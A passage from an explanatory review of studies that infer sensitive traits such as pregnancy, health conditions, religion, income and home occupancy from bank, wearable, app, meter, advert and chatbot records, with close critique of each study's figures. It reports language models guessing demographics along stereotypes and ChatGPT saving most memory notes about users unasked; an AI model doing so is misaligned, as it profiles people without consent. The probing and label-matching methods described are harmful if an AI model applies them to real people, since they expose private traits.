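Ostroukhov and colleagues tested PRAGMA on six tasks: predicting whether a borrower will default within a year, whether a case is fraud, whether a customer will become profitable, whether someone who abandoned a credit application will open a reminder, whether a payment will recur next month, and which products a customer will take up. They compared it with Revolut's task-specific models but published only relative changes, because they consider the absolute figures commercially sensitive.

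The best results come from fine-tuning, which adjusts a small fraction of the network for each task. The paper also gives the gain from fine-tuning over a probe on the unchanged embedding. The last column shows the probe's performance for the largest model, which has a billion parameters, calculated by dividing one ratio by the other. PR-AUC summarises precision across all levels of recall, and mean average precision is a similar measure averaged over several products.

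| Task | Measure | Fine-tuned PRAGMA against task-specific model | Probe against task-specific model (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit default | PR-AUC | +130% | +109% |
| Opening a reminder | PR-AUC | +79% | +16% |
| Fraud | Recall | +65% | +45% |
| Fraud | Precision | +17% | −6% |
| Product take-up | Mean average precision | +41% | −16% |
| Recurring payments | F1 | +6% | +3% |
| Profitability | AUROC | +3% | −1% |

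The embedding alone was therefore a large improvement for credit default, but worse than the existing model for product take-up. The relative figures are also consistent with a wide range of accuracies. For credit default, the fine-tuned model's AUROC was 12.4% higher, which could mean a rise from 0.65 to 0.73 or from 0.80 to 0.90. Because an AUROC can't exceed 1, the earlier model scored at most 0.89, but its score can't be estimated more closely from the paper.

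On a seventh problem, money laundering, a probe on PRAGMA's embeddings scored 47% below Revolut's existing system. That system uses links between customers, while PRAGMA processes each history separately. Such an embedding profiles one person's behaviour and captures other people only as far as they appear in that person's record.

None of these tasks concerns health, religion or ethnicity, although a prediction of default is sensitive in the broad sense. Whether PRAGMA's embeddings reveal such attributes is unknown, but researchers have tested similar models on predicting age and gender.

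### Age and gender from bank transactions

The evidence comes mainly from two public datasets. One has about 44 million transactions from 50,000 bank customers, 30,000 of whom are labelled with an age group. The other has records from 8,400 customers labelled by gender. Both give only relative dates, and the entries contain little more than amounts, spending categories or transaction types.

Sakhno, Sergeev and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding-Aware Feature Discovery*, compared several networks from the Russian bank Sber's AI laboratory and elsewhere. Embeddings trained by matching parts of the same customer's history gave an AUROC of 0.888 for gender, and embeddings trained to predict the next event gave 0.849. Their accuracies for age group were 64.5% and 54.0%, respectively. How good these accuracies are depends on the number of age groups and how evenly customers are spread across them.

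The choice of training task affects what an embedding retains. On a third dataset, Sakhno and colleagues tried to reconstruct summary statistics from the embeddings. The matching model's embeddings accounted for 82% of the variation in statistics about spending categories, compared with 27% for the next-event model's. Spending categories help predict gender, which may explain part of the matching model's lead. However, on a private dataset with millions of bank customers, the two approaches performed almost equally well on both attributes.

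In earlier work from the same laboratory, simple totals and averages for each customer predicted gender about as well as a language model. *LLM4ES* (Shestov, Zoloev and colleagues, 2025) converted transactions into text and fine-tuned a language model on them, with a reported AUROC of 0.875 for gender, against 0.877 for the totals and averages. The language model did better on age, with 0.659 against 0.629. The paper labels these figures AUROC, but Sakhno and colleagues report nearly identical results for the same method and dataset as accuracy, so one of the labels is probably wrong.

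### Apple's model of a week of behaviour

Erturk and colleagues used richer records. Their participants contributed about 15 million weeks of data, with 27 hourly measures including steps, exercise time, heart rate, walking speed, stair speed and body mass. Many values are missing because people take their watches off and because a watch estimates some measures, such as fitness, only after certain workouts. The researchers filled each gap with the average across all participants and gave each measure a second column marking which values were real, so each week became a table of 168 hours by 54 columns.

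The network is a Mamba-2, a type of state-space model. At each hour it updates a running summary by keeping part of the old one and adding part of the new input, and it learns from the data how much of each to use. It goes through the week once forwards and once backwards, and the average of its outputs over all hours is the embedding. Of the nine combinations of network and input format tested, this one predicted age best. The same kind of network trained to fill in blanks had a mean error for age of 6.4 years, compared with about 4 years for the corresponding model trained to match weeks.

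After further tuning, a probe on the final embedding estimated age with a mean error of 3.67 years, compared with 7.89 years for simple weekly averages and standard deviations. Adding an embedding of the optical pulse signal reduced the error to 2.46 years.

The age estimates, like the AUROC of 0.999 for sex, benefit from label leakage, because some of the input measures already depended on the wearer's age and sex. Erturk and colleagues accept this because they use the two tasks to check the quality of the embedding and don't propose them as products. The leakage makes the network look more capable than it is, but it does not reduce the privacy risk, because anyone who receives these measures with the age and sex columns deleted can still recover much of what those columns contained.

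Leakage can be harder to spot. Burakov's transaction data end in December 2022, so nearly every client seemed to stop using the bank the following month. One version of EventGPT appeared much better at predicting which clients would leave, until Burakov found that it was recognising the final month and removed that month from the test.

No such obvious shortcut explains the pregnancy result. The AUROC was 0.873 from the pulse signal alone and 0.864 from behaviour alone, but the two together reached 0.921, so they carry partly different information. The positive examples came from 430 pregnancies among 385 participants, and the comparison group included 24,225 women under 50. Testing used a fifth of the participants, so the result depends on roughly 80 women who had been pregnant.

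Erturk and colleagues counted every week from nine months before a delivery to one month after it as pregnancy. The AUROC does not separate early pregnancy from late pregnancy, which is surely easier to detect because walking and heart rate have changed a great deal by then. They included only pregnancies that ended in a delivery, so the study provides no direct evidence about miscarriage or abortion.

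The participants were US volunteers who owned an iPhone and an Apple Watch. About 36% were women and 79% were white, and their average age was 41. The researchers warn that women, older adults and ethnic minorities are underrepresented, that many labels are self-reported, and that the model may perform differently on other companies' devices.

### How few labels a new inference needs

Apple's researchers added pregnancy labels only when they fitted the probe. Other probes used the same embeddings to predict, with varying success, answers to 47 survey questions about illnesses and medicines, including depression, heart failure and antipsychotic drugs.

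Even very sparse records can support such probes. Wu, Zhu and Xu (2026), in *Physical activities enable scalable foundation modelling for broad-spectrum health prediction*, trained a network only on step counts, which they describe as a "privacy-preserving" alternative to raw sensor data. Probes on its embeddings of a week of steps nevertheless gave a mean AUROC of 0.73 over 21 health conditions, with 0.85 for diabetes and 0.66 for depression. Some of this accuracy may reflect age, since older people tend to walk less and to have more of these illnesses, but an insurer could still use the score to avoid customers with diabetes.

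Elaborate networks are not always more accurate than older methods. In the same study, a logistic regression on 99 hand-made step statistics had a mean AUROC of 0.71. In Burakov's data, hand-made features predicted product purchases slightly better than the embeddings (0.808 against 0.787). The main advantage of embeddings is that an analyst has to build them only once. To estimate a new attribute from raw records, someone has to work out which entries might be informative and construct features from them. With stored embeddings, the analyst needs only a list of people known to have the attribute and some who don't.

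Ostroukhov and colleagues report that fitting a probe to PRAGMA typically takes a couple of minutes, and that Revolut uses probes to check whether a task is worth pursuing. An employee could probe for a sensitive attribute just as quickly. Researchers fit similar probes to the internal activations of chatbots.

"A few labels" generally means hundreds of positive cases, though. Apple's pregnancy probe was trained on data from about 300 women. Wu and colleagues obtained almost the same mean AUROC with 30% of their labelled data as with all of it (0.726 against 0.732), but with 10%, their probe for gout scored 0.44, which is worse than guessing. A retailer with a baby registry could easily have enough examples of pregnancy, but a dozen customers known to have a rare disease would probably be too few.

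An attribute can also influence a decision even when nobody has fitted a probe for it. Apple's model predicted heart failure less well within age groups than the pulse-based model did, with an AUROC of 0.62 compared with 0.75 among participants aged 33 or younger. Erturk and colleagues think this probably shows that the embedding contains demographic information and that the heart-failure probe relies on it. A lender who used an embedding to predict default could similarly rely on age or sex, even if neither was an input.

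### Stored and shared user states

Companies have reason to store embeddings, because computing one from thousands of events takes a lot of processing and several teams can use the result. Burakov used a single set of embeddings for ten prediction tasks.

*SeqFold* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for turning customers' histories into profiles at the online retailer Coupang. A network processes up to 2,000 actions per customer, such as searches, clicks and purchases. SeqFold condenses the network's output into a set of running totals, in which each action counts according to a learned weight and fades with age at a learned rate, and then reduces each total to 64 bits. The customer's entire state takes up 2,048 bytes. The uncompressed version was 3,400 times larger and scored only about 2% higher on the network's own prediction task. At the compressed size, the states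 of 26 million people, the number of records in Revolut's training data, would fit into 53 gigabytes.

Coupang's researchers tested the same codes in product search and in the feature that completes search queries, and both improved slightly. Each application has its own decoder, trained to extract the relevant information from the codes. A decoder trained to find pregnant customers would work the same way. The team training it would need labels but no access to anyone's purchases, so deleting the purchases would not prevent this if the codes remained.

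SeqFold can also produce a customer's state at any earlier moment, so that a model can learn from past situations without using information from the future. An analyst could use the same function to retrieve the early-pregnancy states of customers whose due dates the company learned later, and train a classifier on those states. Coupang periodically retrains the underlying network, and a classifier might then need refitting, but this takes little work if the labels are still available.

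Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that compact states "can still encode sensitive behavioral signals" and recommend privacy, retention and access rules for them, but did not test which attributes the states reveal. Sakhno and colleagues have tried to remove chosen information from embeddings through training. However, someone must first decide what to remove, and a stored state may contain sensitive attributes that nobody has thought to look for.

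## What app use, purchases, media and household records reveal

The best-known early study of sensitive attributes in behavioural records is *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), in which Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel used Facebook Likes, the clicks with which a user endorses a page, photo or post. According to *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, they built a table of 55,000 Likes with a 1 wherever a user had clicked, compressed it to 100 components, and predicted each attribute from those. This was an early form of embedding and probe, but the table has no dates, so its input is a set of actions and not a sequence.

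According to a talk abstract from the Data Science Lab, the model distinguished gay from straight men in 88% of cases, African Americans from white Americans in 95%, and Democrats from Republicans in 85%. These figures are AUROCs, but Solove describes the one for race as correctly identifying people 95% of the time, which would be a stronger result. Suppose 5% of men are gay, the scores of gay and straight men follow bell curves of equal width, and someone sets the model to find half of the gay men. With an AUROC of 0.88, about two in three of the men it flagged would be straight.

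Income is harder to predict. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) used Likes and status updates to predict the incomes of 2,623 Americans. The predictions had a correlation of up to 0.43 with actual income, so they accounted for at most about 18% of the variation between people.

*What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* (Hinds and Joinson, 2018), the overview Solove cites, covers 327 studies up to October 2018. It examines 14 attributes unevenly. Gender appears in 241 studies and age in 157, but political orientation in only 33, ethnicity in 20, health in nine, religion in eight and sexual orientation in seven. A series of workshops that gave every team the same datasets produced 105 of the gender papers. Most of the gender studies analysed what people wrote, and only nine used data about apps. The overview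 is therefore good evidence that writing reveals gender, with accuracy often reaching 80%, but much thinner evidence about behaviour and the most sensitive attributes.

### Mini-apps at Alipay

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Tell Your Secrets*, ran a far larger test at Alipay, a Chinese payment app with more than 1.3 billion users. Alipay is a "super-app", inside which people open mini-apps to order food, pay bills or hail a taxi. The researchers, some of whom work for Alipay's owner, Ant Group, used two histories that its servers collect in normal operation:

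- The usage history lists up to 200 recently used mini-apps, with the category of each and the number of times the person opened it in the past 30 days.
- The operation history records which button, if any, the person pressed in each half-second of a 100-second period.

Neither the usage history nor the operation history includes typed text or payment amounts, and companies have treated both histories as harmless. Of 31 super-apps' privacy policies, only WeChat's mentioned collecting the usage history, and none mentioned the operation history. Cai and colleagues therefore consider an employee in advertising or lending who can see these histories but not customers' personal details. The employee could find labels for a few hundred customers by matching their phone numbers to leaked databases.

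Alipay invited 38.4 million active users to supply the labels for the experiment, and 288,895 agreed. The researchers kept the 219,826 who shared every attribute and whose answers matched the company's records. They trained a neural network on 200 of these people, used another 200 to adjust its confidence, and tested it on the rest.

The model's accuracy averaged 65.2% over seven attributes. That is 21 percentage points higher than random guessing among the possible answers (44%), but about 10 points higher than always giving the most common answer (about 55%).

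Most of that advantage comes from totals. The usage history alone gave 61.1% accuracy. The operation history, which has finer timing, gave 54.4%, no better on average than always guessing the most common answer. Adding it to the usage history raised accuracy by four percentage points, but this gain may have little to do with the order of the clicks, because people also differ in how many buttons they press. The study did not test this by shuffling the clicks.

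### Why 95.5% applies to one sample in six

The study's headline figure, an accuracy of 95.5%, applies only where the model was confident. For each possible answer i, the network produces a score oᵢ, and it turns the highest score into a confidence:

confidence = exp(o_max/t) / Σᵢ exp(oᵢ/t)

Neural networks trained in the usual way tend to be overconfident, and the constant t, called the temperature, corrects this. If two answers score 3 and 0, the confidence in the higher-scoring one is 95% at t = 1 but 82% at t = 2. Cai and colleagues chose t so that confidence matched accuracy among the 200 extra users. The attack then answers only when its confidence exceeds 90%, and otherwise returns "unknown".

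| Attribute | Accuracy of always giving the most common answer | Samples with confidence above 90% | Accuracy on those samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.3% | 11.0% | 97.7% |
| City tier (three levels) | 43.4% | 12.0% | 97.3% |
| Age (four groups) | 38.0% | 23.9% | 98.6% |
| Owns property | 51.4% | 4.9% | 99.0% |
| Owns a vehicle | 79.0% | 14.7% | 91.9% |
| Married | 69.7% | 19.9% | 93.5% |
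| Has children | 53.6% | 25.8% | 91.3% |

On average, the model was confident about 16.1% of samples. Its accuracy over all samples was 65.2%, so it must have been correct on only 59% of the others.

Most users whom the model classified with high confidence behaved in ways that gave direct evidence of the trait. Among them, vehicle owners opened one fuel company's mini-app 3.1 times on average, and non-owners almost never did. Non-owners used shared bicycles 12.5 times, compared with 2.6 for owners. Property owners paid electricity bills, and people without property browsed rental listings. These users were the easiest to classify, so the contrasts between them exaggerate the differences in the whole population.

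Average accuracy is a poor guide to privacy risk when a model is much more accurate on the cases where it is confident. Even with an average accuracy of 65%, someone who wants to sell a list of property owners can discard the doubtful cases and keep a list that is almost entirely correct. Customers can't tell whether they are on it. Someone marked "unknown" could also be classified later, because the history is renewed each month and a new sample may raise the model's confidence above the threshold.

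The 16% figure is also an average over separate attributes, so it understates how many people had at least one attribute inferred confidently. That share is at least 25.8%, because the model was confident about parenthood in 25.8% of samples. It would be 71% if confidence in each attribute were independent of confidence in the others. The paper does not report the actual share.

If Alipay's other users behave like the volunteers, the 16% would be about 209 million people. Even with an error rate of 4.5%, about 9 million of them would get a wrong label that the model assigns more than 90% confidence.

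### Purchases and playlists

Berke and colleagues found that purchases can reveal gender and diabetes, but the evidence that purchases reveal personality is weaker, even when the dataset is very large. *Behavioural entropy as an individual difference* uses two years of records from 20.6 million customers of a British retail chain to measure the entropy of their behaviour, which is higher when behaviour is more varied and less predictable. In districts with higher entropy, residents scored higher on openness and lower on neuroticism, and a larger share of them voted Remain in the EU referendum.

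The study presents this as support for inferring personality from shopping histories, but it compares districts rather than people, so its effective sample is a few hundred places. Cities may have both more varied shops and more open residents. If so, a varied basket would be weak evidence of the shopper's own openness.

In *From Beats to Breaches*, Cecconello, Conti and colleagues (2026) used more than 10,000 public playlists from 739 Spotify users to predict 15 attributes of each user. They summarised each playlist with 111 numbers, such as the average tempo and the share of unpopular artists, and treated each user's playlists as an unordered set. The study therefore can't show whether song order or changes in a user's taste would improve the predictions.

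The study's best-performing network links any two playlists that share a song, so one listener's playlists can affect the estimate for another. Its macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each possible answer, was 0.60 for marital status, 0.59 for alcohol use, 0.50 for gender, 0.43 for neuroticism, 0.38 for age and 0.18 for country.

The paper calls the threat "alarmingly accurate", partly because a "random" classifier did much worse, scoring 0.40 for marital status and 0.27 for gender. But that classifier's scores don't vary between test sets, which suggests that it gives everyone the same answer. Macro F1 penalises this heavily, because each answer that a classifier never gives scores zero. If marital status has two possible values, as a score of 0.40 for a constant answer implies, flipping a coin would score about 0.49, which is not much worse than the network's 0.60.

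Simpler models that made a prediction from each playlist and averaged the results often did nearly as well as the network. For gender, the best of these scored 0.47, compared with 0.50 for the network. A simpler model did best on five of the 15 attributes, including smoking and occupation.

### Steps and electricity

Step counts allow a better test of whether timing matters. *You Are How You Walk* (Surma, Rahman and colleagues, 2023) used a week of data from 997 people aged 30 to 91 in a German health study. Each wore a small thigh sensor that counted their steps in every 15-second interval, giving 40,320 counts per person. The researchers predicted each person's gender, whether they were under 55, and whether they had at least a master's degree. They excluded the few participants with the least education.

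The best AUROCs were 0.78 for both age and gender, and 0.65 for education. Age was the most straightforward to infer, because older people tend to walk more slowly. The highest step count in each eight-hour period was enough for an AUROC of 0.74. These periods roughly separate night, working hours and leisure, so the summary keeps some information about the time of day.

Predictions of gender from summaries of fixed periods scored only about 0.67. The score rose to 0.78 when the researchers divided the record into bouts of walking, separated by at least two minutes of rest, and used a network to process the steps within each bout in order. This is some of the clearest evidence in these studies that a sequence can contain information about a trait that its totals don't.

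The result for education probably mostly reflects age. Older participants had fewer degrees, and a network designed and trained to predict age scored 0.637 when the researchers used its output to predict education, almost as good as the best model trained on education itself.

Surma and colleagues produced 149,433 results from different combinations of features and classifiers, so some were bound to look good by chance. One gender classifier scored 0.87 on a single split of the data. When the researchers retested the most promising methods on five splits, the best score was 0.78. Apple's wearable model estimated age far more precisely, but it used many more kinds of measurement and data from far more people.

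An electricity meter can reveal whether anyone is at home, which changes several times a day. *How good is good enough?* (2015) explains that a home usually uses more power when it is occupied, and that meters are a cheaper and less conspicuous way to detect occupancy than sensors in each room. Occupancy suits a model with hidden states. *Avoiding Occupancy Detection from Smart Meter using Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) describes an earlier study that used a model related to the HMM to estimate how many people were in a three-person home.

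Even infrequent readings can reveal when a home is empty. French smart meters record consumption every 30 minutes, and *Occupancy Detection Based on Electricity Consumption* (2023), from the French company Hello Watt, uses such data to find vacant periods. Fridges and water heaters keep running in an empty home, so the method looks for changes in the pattern of consumption and for the regular spikes of appliances that run by themselves. Hello Watt wants to use the vacant periods to estimate how much each of these appliances consumes, so that customers can reduce their bills. A burglar could use the same periods to learn when a home is normally empty.

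Timing is essential because a daily total can't show when people left home. A household's record also covers everyone who lives there, including those who never signed a contract with the supplier.

The number of homes studied is very small. *Hybrid Transformer-RNN Architecture for Household Occupancy Detection Using Low-Resolution Smart Meter Data* (2023) uses what it calls the largest public dataset for occupancy detection, which covers six Swiss households. Residents recorded their presence on a tablet, or infrared sensors detected it. The hourly averages cover 449 days from five homes, or more than 10,000 hours, but these homes may differ from others in their heating, appliances and residents' working hours.

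### What advertisers learn from responses

An advertiser can also provoke behaviour, instead of waiting for it, by showing adverts to chosen groups and seeing who responds. Meta, for example, lets advertisers select people by household income or by the age of their children. If a named person comments on an advert aimed at parents of toddlers, the advertiser learns that Meta has probably classified that person as the parent of a toddler.

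In *Reckless Designs and Broken Promises*, Kieserman, Andreou and colleagues (2026) tested whether advertisers can see who responds to their adverts. For ethical reasons, they targeted all adults in the United States and explained the experiment in the advert. On TikTok, they could see the names and profile pictures of both people who commented, but not of the one who clicked "like". They could identify all four people who reacted on Facebook, and 10 of 11 commenters and eight of 14 people who reacted on Instagram. Some of these Facebook and Instagram accounts were private. TikTok and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, both tell users that they do not reveal such information to advertisers.

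A single response to a targeted advert is weak evidence about anything beyond membership of the targeted group. *Attribute Inference from Interactive Targeted Ads* (Li, 2026) simulated what an advertiser could learn from a long series of campaigns. Each run had 160 campaigns and 8,000 synthetic users, some with a hidden interest in health. The simulated advertiser added up the evidence from all the campaigns, as the shop did for a fixed trait, so their order made no difference. A campaign with no visible response also counted, but only as weak evidence, because the user may never have seen the advert.

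The AUROC rose to 0.636 after 160 campaigns. When the platform reported only the total number of responses, the AUROC was 0.5, no better than chance. Even with names visible, the advertiser reached 70% confidence either way for only 17% of users. Campaigns that combined three targeting criteria gave an AUROC of 0.501, compared with 0.628 for a single criterion, because they reached too few people who responded.

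The simulation shows how such an attack would work, but it can't measure the risk on a real platform, because Li chose how strongly an interest in health affects the chance of responding. The simulated users also responded often, leaving about one visible response each over 160 campaigns, or one per 154 users per campaign. In the real test, Kieserman and colleagues could identify 24 people after roughly 43,000 views, or about one per 1,800 views. Their advert was unusual, but at that rate an advertiser would need many more campaigns to learn as much.

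### Which attributes come out well

Researchers have been able to estimate age and gender from nearly every type of record they have tried, but some work much better than others. For gender, AUROCs range from 0.78 for steps to above 0.9 for purchases, while playlists improve only modestly on guessing. Attributes that require particular actions can also be inferred well, at least for people who perform them. Car owners have to refuel, for example, and people at home usually switch something on.

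Education, income and personality have no such characteristic action, so estimates of them are weaker. These estimates may also depend on another attribute, as the estimate of education from steps seems to depend on age. An estimate of education that depends on age will be systematically wrong about people whose education is unusual for their age, such as pensioners with doctorates.

The newer studies of mini-apps, playlists, step counts and electricity meters did not test religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. The main evidence here for these attributes is still the 2013 Facebook study, which used public endorsements. People often choose these to express who they are, so the study's accuracy may not carry over to records of clicks or electricity use.

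As with the bank data, totals seem to be enough for much of what these records reveal about traits, with the walking bouts as the main exception. Timing matters more for states such as occupancy, where the analyst wants to know when the state began or ended.

The playlist and step studies are small, with 739 and 997 people, so differences of a few hundredths between methods may be chance. The Alipay study is large enough to avoid that problem, but fewer than 1% of the users invited agreed to take part. The researchers found that participants matched national statistics on attributes such as age and marital status, but they may still have used the app differently from other users. Heavy users, for example, may be more willing to volunteer and also easier to predict.

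Small training samples can also make the risk look lower than it is. The Alipay model was trained on 200 labelled people, but about 6% of the app's users, nearly 80 million people, have stated whether they are married. A model trained on even a small fraction of those labels would probably make confident predictions about many more people.

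## What conversations, phone contents and assistant logs reveal

Almost all the estimates described so far needed labelled examples, often hundreds of them. A general-purpose language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can estimate an attribute without them. It can also process material that analysts struggle to turn into features by hand, such as chats, calendar entries and screenshots.

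### Inference without labelled examples

A language model learns by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. In that text, someone who asks about prayer times at a mosque is usually Muslim, and someone revising for school exams is usually young. These associations improve the model's predictions, so it learns them without labels, as the networks trained on bank records do.

To use a language model for inference, an analyst puts a person's record into a prompt and asks a question. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, told a model that it was an expert demographic predictor, asked for two or three sentences of reasoning, and then required one answer from a list, such as "Male, Female". The prior and the likelihoods come from the model's training text, rather than from the shop's customers as in the lotion example. To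 estimate another attribute, the analyst only has to rewrite the prompt.

Inferring personal attributes from activity logs is very cheap. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to estimate 17 attributes from each of 4,000 logs for $46.49, or just over one cent per log. GPT-5.5 cost $1,079.88 for the same work and was only slightly more accurate (27.8% against 26.3%).

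The disadvantage is that the associations may not fit the people in the record, and an analyst without labels can't measure how often the model is wrong. When a record contains no useful evidence, many models make a default guess. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 questions chosen to contain no clue about who was asking, such as what to know before going on a cruise. They asked each model to infer the person's gender, race, wealth, location and education, and counted declining as the correct response. GPT-5 almost always declined, but GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 nearly always guessed. Most models' guesses leaned towards male, white, well-off, urban and highly educated. The prompt invited a guess, so the test doesn't show that models make these assumptions unasked.

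### ChatGPT histories without the self-descriptions

Zaman and Garimella tested this kind of inference on complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who donated them for payment and completed a survey. The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download, to flag messages in which users stated their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. After removing these messages, they used the same model to estimate each user's country, gender and age group from the rest.

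For comparison, the researchers trained a conventional classifier on the users' survey answers, using word frequencies, writing style and topics. The table gives weighted F1 scores.

| Attribute | Always the most common answer | Trained classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age (four groups) | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The language model did better than a classifier trained with labels, although the difference for age was small. The country result is impressive because the model had to name a country without a list of options. But some clues were obvious, since many Brazilians write in Portuguese, and place names may also have remained in the text. The paper's methods section mentions name-detection software only for counting disclosures, while its discussion describes the histories as filtered for names. If the names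 stayed in, a question about buses in Lagos would have been a strong clue. The result shows that deleting self-descriptions does not hide a user's country, but it does not show that writing style alone reveals it.

Zaman and Garimella repeated the test on the first 5% of each history, the first 10%, and so on up to the whole history.

| Share of history | Country | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
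| 5% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

They also measured how much of the history the model needed before its answer was correct and stayed correct. Among users for whom this happened, the median was 5%, the smallest share tested, for country and gender, and 70% for age. An early correct answer isn't always a sign of strong evidence, because a model that guesses "male" by default will be right about men immediately. For gender, the median was 5% for men but 20% for women.

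A longer record should generally make a fixed trait easier to estimate if an analyst combines the evidence properly. The language model did not consistently do better with longer records. It placed 94% of Brazilians correctly from the first quarter of their histories, but only 81% from the whole. The paper doesn't explain this drop, which suggests that the model was not weighing all the messages as Bayes' rule requires.

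### Errors that follow stereotypes

The model correctly identified the gender of 50% of the women and 89% of the men. It labelled 165 of the 360 women as men, but only 56 of the 697 men as women. It did not place any of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the correct age group. It correctly identified the nationality of 95% of Indians, 75% of Nigerians and 53% of Pakistanis.

Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations and found four recurring stereotypes:

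- Technical subjects, such as Linux or finance, suggest a man.
- Advanced technical skill suggests someone in a Western country.
- Fluent English without local expressions suggests an American.
- Modern software and other contemporary interests suggest a young person.

These explanations may not be the real causes of the errors. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* that language models are very unreliable at describing how they arrived at an answer. But the error rates don't depend on the explanations and fit gender and age stereotypes well.

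The paper's discussion says the model mistook the misclassified Nigerians and Pakistanis for Americans or Britons, but this can't be true of all of them, given the paper's own counts. The model got the country wrong for about 140 people in these two groups, and it named the United States or the United Kingdom only 113 times across all four countries. Its precision for India implies that it also mistook about 59 people from the other three countries for Indians.

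### Chats compared with searches and videos

Of the Indian participants, 212 also donated their Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing histories. Zaman and Garimella used nearly identical prompts on each record and again reported weighted F1.

| Record | Age | Gender | Religion | Education | Income | Voting preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
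| Google searches | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| YouTube searches | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| YouTube viewing | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

The paper gives no baselines for this group, which makes the scores look better than they are. Because 174 of the 212 participants were men, always answering "male" would score 0.74 for gender. The model correctly identified about 20 of the 38 women from their chats and 23 from their Google searches, a difference of only a few people. For religion, if 80% of the participants were Hindu, roughly the share in India's population, always answering "Hindu" would score 0.71, the same as the model's score from chats.

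The score of 0.83 for religion from YouTube searches is more convincing, because people search there for prayers, rituals and readings of scripture. Similarly characteristic actions made car owners easy to recognise at Alipay. Chats gave the best scores for age, education and voting preference. Zaman and Garimella think this is because people describe their circumstances at greater length in a chat than in a search.

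### What a phone's contents give away

Phone apps can ask for access to photos, contacts, calendars and location. For *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) built an app, Priva-See, to find out what a language model could infer from this data, and 465 American adults installed it. The app uploaded up to 5,000 contacts, up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, the phone's current location and 10 photos. It prioritised photos likely to be revealing, such as screenshots and pictures in folders with names like "private" or "secret". It also kept the organisation listed for each contact, because people often use that field to note how they know someone, as in "John Smith, Tinder".

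Two publicly downloadable models analysed the data, and a further step selected the five conclusions most likely to be sensitive, specific and accurate. This took less than three minutes on average. About a quarter of the conclusions concerned location, 17% finances, 8.5% medical conditions, 4.5% religion and 1.4% sexual orientation. One participant confirmed a conclusion that they had ADHD and were taking the drug Concerta.

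Participants rated 48.8% of Priva-See's conclusions accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate, and 31% somewhat or extremely inaccurate. Radway and colleagues compare this with a finding that data brokers were right about age and gender together only 24.4% of the time. But a broker has to answer the same question about everyone, whereas Priva-See could choose what to claim about each person. Some of its claims were general enough to fit many people, such as owning a home in the suburbs. Others came straight from a document, such as a car insurance policy number. The study didn't test how often participants would have accepted conclusions drawn from someone else's phone. The 48.8% therefore measures how often participants rated claims accurate when the app could choose the easiest ones to make, not how likely it is to get a particular attribute right.

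Wrong assumptions about income made up a third of the inaccuracies. The model sometimes inferred people's income from their neighbourhood, and the participants were poorer than Americans in general. In another 12% of cases the information was correct but was about someone else. For example, the model inferred from photos that one participant had a personal connection to a horse, but the person in the pictures was the participant's daughter. Calendars, contacts and photos also contain information about other people, who never gave the app permission.

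After seeing the conclusions, participants were less comfortable sharing all four types of data, especially photos, and 52% said they would change how they grant permissions. The study did not track whether they did.

### What an assistant's requests reveal

An AI assistant that plans a trip or compares products sends requests, known as tool calls, to other companies' software, such as a map service or a shop's catalogue. The company that receives a request can see what it contains but not the user's conversation. Addresses, travel times and modes of transport in these requests could give clues to a user's home, health or religion.

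Duan and colleagues invented 1,000 users with 17 attributes each. They had a language model play each user in four tasks, covering travel, health, shopping and career learning, while an assistant carried out the tasks with real tools. Given the log of one task, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the default attacker model, estimated 26.25% of the attributes correctly, compared with 17.97% without a log. With all four of a user's logs linked, it estimated 32.77% correctly.

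These averages include names, phone numbers, email addresses and government ID numbers, which the model almost never recovered (35 correct out of 16,000). Without these identifiers, its accuracy from one task was about 34%, compared with at most 23.5% for guessing. It identified citizenship correctly in 58% of cases and religious belief in 50%.

The content of the assistant's requests mattered far more than their order. Inferences from tool names and the sequence of calls alone were only 14.5% accurate, worse than guessing. Adding the content of the requests raised accuracy to 27.7%, slightly higher than with the complete log. Most of the risk would therefore remain if a company deleted the answers but kept the requests.

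The model was also poor at identifying when it had good evidence. When asked to select only the attributes that a log supported, it selected 17% and was right about fewer than half of those.

It is hard to say how well these results apply to real users. A language model wrote each task with access to the invented user's full profile, so the tasks may reflect the user's attributes more often, and more stereotypically, than real requests would. On the other hand, the model was instructed to leave out unrelated sensitive information, which real people sometimes include.

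### What ChatGPT writes down about its users

ChatGPT's memory feature saves short notes about a user for later conversations. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed data that 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, had obtained from OpenAI under the GDPR and donated. Fifteen of them had no notes, and the other 65 had 2,050 in total. ChatGPT had saved 96% of these notes without an explicit request, such as "remember", in the user's preceding message.

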